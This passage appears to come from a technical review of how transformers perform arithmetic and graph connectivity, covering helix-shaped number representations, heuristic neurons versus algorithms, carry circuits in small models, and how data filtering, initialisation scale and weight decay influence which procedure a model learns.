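
A third line of work starts from how models represent numbers. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reports that a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on addition relies on periodic signals in its representations of numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found similar signals in GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3.1 without fine-tuning. They describe the representation of a number $a$ with nine quantities: $a$ itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of four periods,

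$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right),\ \sin\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right)\quad\text{for } T=2,5,10,100$$

A straight line combined with a circle forms a helix, and "Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" also uses the word "helix" for a line combined with four circles. According to the paper, the model combines the helices for $a$ and $b$ into one for $a+b$, then gets the answer from that helix. It combines them with the same kind of rotation that Nanda and colleagues found for modular addition.

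The circles alone nearly determine the answer to 36 + 59. If the model gave all four equal weight, some of the candidates would score as follows:

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 94 or 96 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 85 or 105 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 195 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The three short periods determine the last digit but can't distinguish 95 from 85. The period of 100 separates those two by a small margin, and only the straight line separates 95 from 195. The helix thus contains the same two kinds of information as the paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the last digit and the rough size.

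Patching supports the helix as a description of the inputs. When Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J only the fitted helix for the first number, this restored 86% as much of the right answer's score as the full activation did. A fit of the same size that assumed no periods restored 73% as much. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit anything. The helix did worse than the fit without periods on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so it probably isn't the only structure the model uses for numbers.

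The evidence about the calculation itself is less complete. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two helices to the last position, feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines two helices into one, but they suspect that the model uses trigonometric identities. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama 3.1 than in GPT-J or Pythia, although Llama 3.1 was the most accurate. It correctly answered 98.0% of sums of numbers up to 99, compared with 80.5% for GPT-J and 77.2% for Pythia.

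Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a model that computes separate sums on circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 when it answers a question about months. For 6 + 8, the model adds 1 and 3 on the period-5 circle to get 4, and it also gets 4 on the period-10 circle. Changing all the circles together steered the model's answer, but Goodfire scaled the circles to many times their natural size, so the usual doubts about artificial activations apply.

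### An algorithm or a bag of heuristics

The helix and the bag of heuristics look like rival theories, but both could describe the same neurons. A neuron that takes a wave with period 5 and applies a threshold,

$$\max\!\left(0,\ \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi(s-4)}{5}\right)-0.5\right)$$

is active only if the sum $s$ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a remainder heuristic, and Kantamneni and Tegmark as a neuron that reads the helix. The two studies even share two models, GPT-J and Pythia. They disagree mainly about whether the neurons' rules form one procedure.

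*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests that the heuristic neurons in Llama 3 are parts of a digit-by-digit procedure. It divides the model's important neurons into circuits for units, tens and hundreds, and finds that a neuron's rule usually fits its circuit. For example, a neuron for even results belongs to the units circuit, and one for results from 900 to 999 belongs to the hundreds circuit. The evidence is a small, informal comparison of the strongest neurons, which the paper calls preliminary.

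All three of Kantamneni and Tegmark's models get some sums wrong, which is evidence against their using an algorithm, defined as a procedure that is right on every input. Even Llama 3.1 gets about 200 of the 10,000 sums wrong. The best defence of the algorithmic view is that the model carries out a correct procedure with some noise. To support it, researchers would have to find the missing step that combines the two numbers, and show that without noise the size estimate stays within the required limit on every sum. They could also swap only the last digit or only the size estimate between two sums. If the model kept the last digit from 36 + 59 but received the size from 41 + 22, it should answer 65, the number closest to 63 that ends in 5, which is wrong for both sums.

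Supporters of the heuristic view would have to predict which sums the model gets wrong, using only the rules they have found. They would also have to show that no short description generates those rules. A description as short as "one neuron for each range of sums and one for each remainder" could cover thousands of neurons.

A model's errors could help identify which procedure it uses. Column addition without the carry gives answers ten too low, and only on sums that need a carry. A noisy size estimate gives answers ten too high or ten too low, and can do so even on sums that need no carry, such as 31 + 42. A faulty last-digit path gives answers of about the right size that end in the wrong digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that all three models they studied do worse on larger numbers, but either a less precise estimate or fewer training examples could cause that.

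A model's own explanation does not establish how it adds. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The trace for this conversation showed the same parallel paths as before, so the model was probably giving a textbook explanation it had learned from its training data.

Work from 2026 has not resolved the disagreement. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), which swaps the numbers and operations between prompts, concludes that a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models "remains open". *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines whether a model uses the same neurons for a sum in symbols, in words and in code. Different neurons for each form would be evidence against a single procedure for addition.

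### Small models that learn to carry

Small transformers trained only on arithmetic give a much clearer result. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) reports on 44 models trained on addition, subtraction or both, although the groups it lists add up to 40. Each digit is a separate token, and the model writes the answer from left to right, so it has to compute whether a carry reaches the first digit before it has written any of the others.

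The sums 44444 + 55555 = 99999 and 44444 + 55556 = 100000 show how hard this can be. They differ by one in the last column, but every digit of the answer changes. A rough estimate would have to be accurate to one part in 100,000 to get the first digit right. The models instead sort each column into one of three classes:

| Sum of the two digits | What happens |
|---|---|
| 8 or less | no carry |
| 9 | a carry only if one comes in from the right |
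| 10 or more | a carry |

If $S_n$ is the sum of the digits in column $n$, counted from the right, and $V_n$ is 1 when that column passes on a carry, then

$$V_n=1 \text{ if } S_n\ge 10, \text{ or if } S_n=9 \text{ and } V_{n-1}=1$$

and $V_n=0$ otherwise. The answer digit is the last digit of $S_n+V_{n-1}$. This procedure is right for numbers of any length, though each model can handle only the length it was trained on.

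Quirke and colleagues worked out the procedure in a five-digit model, then searched for its parts in fifteen two-layer models that add numbers of 5 to 15 digits. They found the required parts in every model and conclude that the models share one algorithm. The evidence is strongest for the separate parts. Their published map of one of the larger models shows where the model adds digits and sorts columns, but not where it links the carries.

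The models' accuracy fits this conclusion. The two-layer models for up to 13 digits made at most three errors per million questions. An otherwise similar one-layer model for five digits made 12,621, and its predecessor failed when a carry had to pass through several columns. In random sums, a carry runs through every column only about 45 times in a million with five digits and less than once in a trillion with 13. Quirke and colleagues therefore added such cases to the training data and built a separate test set of them by hand. The extra cases did not lower the one-layer model's loss, so the second layer also contributed to the improvement.

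Parts of the procedure also transferred to subtraction. The researchers copied the weights of an addition model into new models and trained them on both operations. In one of these models, 42 of the 48 copied components still in use helped with addition, and 40 helped with subtractions that had a positive answer. Models trained only on subtraction were less accurate.

The small specialised models and the large general ones also differ in their training data and in how they receive numbers, and these differences could explain why the small models appear to learn algorithms and the large ones heuristics. The small models were trained on examples of rare carries and received every digit separately, whereas the language models were trained on general text and received 226 as one token, which gives them no direct access to its digits. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they might reach a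 different conclusion for a language model with single-digit tokens. Kantamneni and Tegmark name one such model, Gemma 2, and note that it must have some further procedure for combining the digits. Tracing a sum like 44444 + 55556 in that model would test whether training on general text can also produce the carry procedure.

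## Getting a model to learn the algorithm

Ye and colleagues track the algorithmic $I$ part and the heuristic $J$ part of a model's weights as it trains on graph connectivity. They work out which training graphs make each part grow.

### Two phases of training

Ye and colleagues trained a one-layer disentangled transformer for 10,000 steps on random graphs with eight nodes. The energy shares of the $I$ and $J$ parts both grew for roughly the first 200 steps. After that, the $I$ share kept rising while the $J$ share fell.

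At the start, the model gives most connected pairs too low a score, so raising scores reduces the loss. The $I$ part raises the scores of pairs joined by short paths, and the $J$ part raises the scores of all pairs. Once the easy pairs have high scores, raising them further reduces the loss very little, but the $J$ part's false connections still add to it.

The gradient expresses this as a balance. Let $D_{ij}$ be how fast the score of nodes $i$ and $j$ rises when the $J$ part increases slightly, and let $\phi_{ij}$ be the model's probability that they are connected. With non-negative weights, $D_{ij}$ is never negative, and the loss changes at the rate

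$$\alpha\;\mathbb{E}\Bigg[\underbrace{\sum_{\text{unconnected}} D_{ij}}_{\text{penalty}}\;-\;\underbrace{\sum_{\text{connected}}\frac{1-\phi_{ij}}{\phi_{ij}}\,D_{ij}}_{\text{reward}}\Bigg]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training graphs and $\alpha$ is the constant in the loss. Training shrinks the $J$ part when the penalty is larger and strengthens it when the reward is larger. An unconnected pair always counts in full, while a connected pair counts less as the model becomes more confident about it.

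In a graph of two four-node cliques, $D_{ij}$ is the same for every pair in a one-layer model without a $J$ part, so we can set it to 1. Leaving out each node's pairing with itself, there are 12 connected and 16 unconnected pairs:

| Probability for each connected pair | Reward | Penalty | Effect on the $J$ part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 108 | 16 | grows |
| 50% | 12 | 16 | shrinks |
| 90% | 1.3 | 16 | shrinks |

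A connected graph has no unconnected pairs, so it can only strengthen the $J$ part. If the graph is within the model's capacity, this effect fades as the $I$ part makes the model confident about every pair. It doesn't fade in the same way on graphs beyond capacity. In a chain of eight nodes, for example, 10 of the 28 pairs are more than three steps apart. A single layer's $I$ part gives those pairs a score of zero, so only the $J$ part can raise their scores.

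Disconnected graphs are therefore essential, because without them a model could always be right in training by calling every pair connected. About 86% of the random graphs in this experiment are disconnected.

The balance also gives a rough estimate of how much of the $J$ part should survive. Suppose a one-layer model is already confident about all pairs within capacity, and let $b$ be the size of its $J$ part. A connected pair beyond capacity then has the score $bD_{ij}$ and, for small $b$, adds about $1/(\alpha b)$ to the reward. Penalty and reward are equal when

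$$b\approx\frac{N}{\alpha P}$$

where $N$ is the average number of such pairs per graph and $P$ is the average penalty. Halving $N$ halves the $J$ part, but only $N=0$ removes it. This fits the mixed-data experiment, in which a small proportion of graphs beyond capacity left some $J$ part in the weights. The estimate assumes non-negative weights, unlike the experiment.

### What the theorem assumes

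Ye and colleagues also analyze where training ends when gradient descent uses weight decay of strength $\lambda$ and resets negative coefficients to zero after each step. They show that this training approaches stationary points, where no small permitted change lowers the loss to first order. They also prove that if the penalty exceeds the reward at a stationary point, the $J$ part there is zero.

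This "dominance condition" depends on the weights that training reaches as well as on the data, so nobody can check it in advance. It also measures penalty and reward in one particular direction, along the heuristic weights $B^*$ that the model has learned. In that direction, the definition of a stationary point implies

$$\text{reward}-\text{penalty}=\frac{\lambda}{\alpha}\,\|B^*\|^2$$

The right side is never negative, so the penalty can't exceed the reward at any stationary point. Both are zero when $B^*$ is zero, because every $D_{ij}$ is then zero too, and otherwise the reward is larger. The theorem requires the penalty to be larger, so it applies to no model. Allowing equality would fix the logic, but the condition would then hold only when $B^*$ is zero, which is what the theorem is supposed to prove.

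Their results about individual graphs avoid this problem because they start from a model without a $J$ part and consider adding one in any direction. They show that a connected graph beyond capacity makes the $J$ part grow, and that a disconnected graph within capacity keeps it from growing if the penalty outweighs the reward on that graph. They don't show whether training ever produces a model without a $J$ part.

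Removing the $J$ part would not guarantee that the model learns the algorithm either. Ye and colleagues conclude that a model without it reaches its full capacity, but the lemma they cite shows only that the model never connects pairs beyond capacity. If all the coefficients of the $I$ part were also zero, the model would connect only direct neighbours. The evidence for choosing the training data carefully is therefore mainly experimental.

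### Training only on graphs within capacity

The remedy is to train only on graphs whose diameter is within the model's capacity, which is $3^L$ for $L$ layers. When Ye and colleagues did this for the one-layer model, the $I$ share rose to nearly 100% and the $J$ part no longer grew.

They then varied the largest diameter allowed in training and tested the models on graphs of two chains. The test setting $k$ was 2 or 3, and appears to count the steps in each chain:

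| Largest diameter in training | Two chains, $k=2$ | Two chains, $k=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | learned | failed |
| 3, the model's capacity | learned | learned |
| 4 | struggled | struggled |

Accuracy depended on the edge probability of the training graphs, but a limit of 3 gave the best results overall. With that limit, the models learned the algorithmic part at edge probabilities from 0.1 to 0.32.

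The failure at a limit of 2 shows that excluding hard graphs isn't enough. Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to transformers' general difficulty with longer problems. The formula for one layer suggests a more specific reason. Without a $J$ part, the score of two nodes three steps apart depends entirely on the coefficient $a_{22}$, which multiplies $A^2$ in the attention scores. A model can classify every graph of diameter 2 correctly with that coefficient at zero, so training on these graphs does little to make the coefficient positive.

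The remedy also worked for the ordinary two-layer transformer that had failed on two chains of ten nodes. After Ye and colleagues retrained it on 20-node random graphs of diameter 9 or less, it generalised to the two-chain graphs and did better on two cliques. This evidence is purely behavioural, because nobody can divide that model's weights into $I$ and $J$ parts.

The explanation does not fit an earlier result. Before trying the filter, Ye and colleagues added layers to the ordinary transformer, and the deeper models failed too. Three layers should give a capacity of 27, and a graph with 20 nodes has a diameter of at most 19, so no training graph should have been beyond capacity. Ye and colleagues might blame the lack of training graphs with diameter 27. But the one-layer models trained up to diameter 2 still handled problems of that size, and the test chains needed only nine steps, a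 distance that occurs in the training graphs. Either an ordinary transformer's capacity does not grow with depth as the theory suggests, or something besides graphs beyond capacity can lead to the heuristic.

### Changing the starting weights

Filtering changes the data, but training can also produce different procedures from the same data. In the sorting study by Gatmiry and colleagues, only the two-stage models, which use both attention layers, sorted much longer inputs. Gatmiry and colleagues found that they could choose which kind of model training produced by changing the scale (standard deviation) of each layer's random starting weights. They trained 100 models per setting on 16 numbers between 1 and 128:

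| Scale of first layer | Scale of second layer | Two-stage models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 26% |
| 0.010 | 0.013 | 100% |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0% |

They suggest that a layer with larger starting weights receives larger gradients and so develops first. If the first layer learns to sort the training sequences by itself, the second has little left to learn. In single-stage models, the second layer almost never attended to the number the model output next, which fits this account.

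The scale has to be chosen carefully. Even at 0.013, some of the two-stage models relied too heavily on the second layer and did worse on long inputs. Scaling both layers equally was less useful. Very large starting weights produced almost all single-stage models, very small ones produced about equal numbers of each kind, and the results in between were hard to predict.

Whether a model became single-stage or two-stage also depended on the difficulty of the task and the size of the model. Nearly all models were single-stage when the numbers ran up to 64, but most were two-stage when they ran up to 512. With numbers up to 256, every model with 32-dimensional embeddings was two-stage, and none with 80-dimensional embeddings was. Gatmiry and colleagues conclude that models learn to use the second layer when the task is hard for their size. Harder sorting tasks thus led to the better procedure,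 whereas in connectivity, graphs beyond the model's capacity favour the heuristic. One difference is that the sorting models could still solve the training inputs.

Four-layer models responded similarly. When all four layers had equal scales, none of 50 models relied on the first attention layer alone. When Gatmiry and colleagues halved the scale of the other three layers, 14 models did, and those models failed on longer inputs.

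This method requires knowing which procedure is better. For finding a minimum, the single-stage models generalised better, so enlarging the second layer could worsen generalisation. The other tasks also needed different scales, so the values in the table are unlikely to transfer to new tasks.

### Weight decay and the amount of data

Weight decay can help an algorithm replace a memorised lookup, as in the modular addition models that grokked. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that grokking occurs when the general solution is more efficient than the memorised one but takes longer to learn. A solution is more efficient if it produces equally confident answers with smaller weights.

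They tested this idea in a simple simulation with two fixed sets of answers, a general set that was right on all inputs and another that was right only on the training inputs. Training could adjust only how strongly each set contributed to the output. When the general set was more efficient but slower to learn, the simulation reproduced grokking. When the general set was less efficient, test loss never fell, and when both sets were learned equally fast, test loss fell without a delay.

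Efficiency depends on the amount of data because a lookup has to store every new example, while an algorithm already covers it. Suppose storing an example adds 0.1 to the squared size of the weights, and the algorithm always needs 200. The algorithm then needs smaller weights than the lookup once there are more than 2,000 examples. Doubling the weight decay doubles the penalty on both, so the critical dataset size stays at 2,000. In this account, stronger weight decay cannot make up for too little data, and below that size it favours the lookup.

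Varma and colleagues tested these predictions on one-layer transformers that added numbers modulo 113. To measure how efficient memorisation is, they trained models on examples with random labels, which a model can only memorise. As the dataset grew, these models needed larger weights to reach the same confidence, while models that had learned the general solution did not.

They also took models that had learned from every possible pair and continued training them on a small subset. Below a critical subset size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero, even though the models had already trained on every pair in the subset. They call this "ungrokking". As they had predicted, changing the strength of weight decay barely affected the final accuracy. They also expected that some models trained on subsets near the critical size might end with a mixture of both solutions. At least six of 200 models trained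 on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs did show a delayed rise to only partial accuracy, in one case 83%.

The strength of weight decay does affect how long grokking takes. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) finds that the delay on modular addition is inversely proportional to the learning rate times the weight decay, and Schiffman reports nearly the same dependence on weight decay in one-layer transformers. Very strong weight decay, however, prevents generalisation. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports these results for ten models per setting on arithmetic modulo 97:

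| Weight decay | Models that generalised | Average time, relative to a weight decay of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 and 0.01 | 0 of 10 each | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 6.0 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 2.3 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 1.0 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 20.8 |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – |

Models that fail to grok with weak weight decay may only have stopped training too soon. In *Small Enough to Know Everything* (2026), the number of models that grokked at a weight decay of 0.01 fell from 10 of 12 to 1 of 12 as model size rose from 12,000 to 50 million weights. At 0.1 and 0.3, every model grokked. The paper suggests that the slower models could have generalised after the 15,000-epoch limit.

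Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, show why too much weight decay does harm, using a model simple enough to solve exactly. Its inputs contain one feature that always reveals the right label, with strength $\varepsilon$, and many irrelevant features that can fit the training labels only by chance. Let $q$ be the share of the labels that the irrelevant features cannot fit. With weight decay $\lambda$, the useful feature's final contribution is

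$$\theta=\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon q}\right)$$

With 400 examples and 360 irrelevant features, $q$ is about 0.1. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, a weight decay of 0.001 is enough to remove the useful feature completely. More examples increase $q$, so it takes more weight decay to remove the feature.

The same model can grok without weight decay, because a weak feature takes a long time to learn. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that grokking without weight decay leaves their explanation incomplete, and suspect that gradient descent itself also favours efficient solutions. Such generalisation may not last. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports models that stopped generalising after very long training without weight decay, even though their training data had not changed.

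All this concerns the choice between an algorithm and a lookup. Weight decay favours solutions that need small weights, and a heuristic can be just as compact as an algorithm. A rule such as "both nodes have at least three neighbours" takes no more storage as the number of graphs grows. The ordinary transformer that failed on two chains and two cliques had also trained with weak weight decay.

### What the filter requires

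Filtering by capacity is the most direct of these remedies for a heuristic, but it requires measuring each example's difficulty and knowing the hardest example the model can solve. For connectivity, the measure is the graph's diameter, which a standard shortest-path program can calculate. Plausible measures for other tasks include the longest run of columns a carry passes through in arithmetic and the number of rearrangements in state tracking. Nobody has a comparable measure for ordinary text, where one sentence may require grammar, factual recall and arithmetic together. Varma and colleagues similarly expect realistic models to contain many circuits that differ in efficiency and learning speed, rather than one lookup competing with one algorithm.

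The capacity is also hard to establish. The limit of $3^L$ applies only to graph connectivity. In the one-layer experiments, setting the limit even one step too low or too high made the results worse. A limit that is too low leaves out the examples that teach the model to use its full depth, and one that is too high rewards the heuristic again.

An investigator could instead try to measure the model's capacity. The ordinary two-layer transformer became unreliable beyond nine steps even when its training data included graphs of larger diameter. The investigator could therefore train a model on all the examples, find the difficulty at which it becomes unreliable, and retrain it on examples up to that point. This would still require a difficulty measure, and it could underestimate the capacity if hard examples were rare in the first round of training.

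Adding examples on which the heuristic fails wouldn't require knowing the capacity. In the gradient balance, disconnected graphs whose nodes have many neighbours increase the penalty, because the $J$ part gives their unconnected pairs especially high scores. Quirke and colleagues gave their addition models extra training on rare carries for a similar reason. But adding such examples requires knowing the heuristic in advance. By the one-layer estimate, it would also shrink the $J$ part without removing it as long as the data still contained connected graphs beyond capacity.
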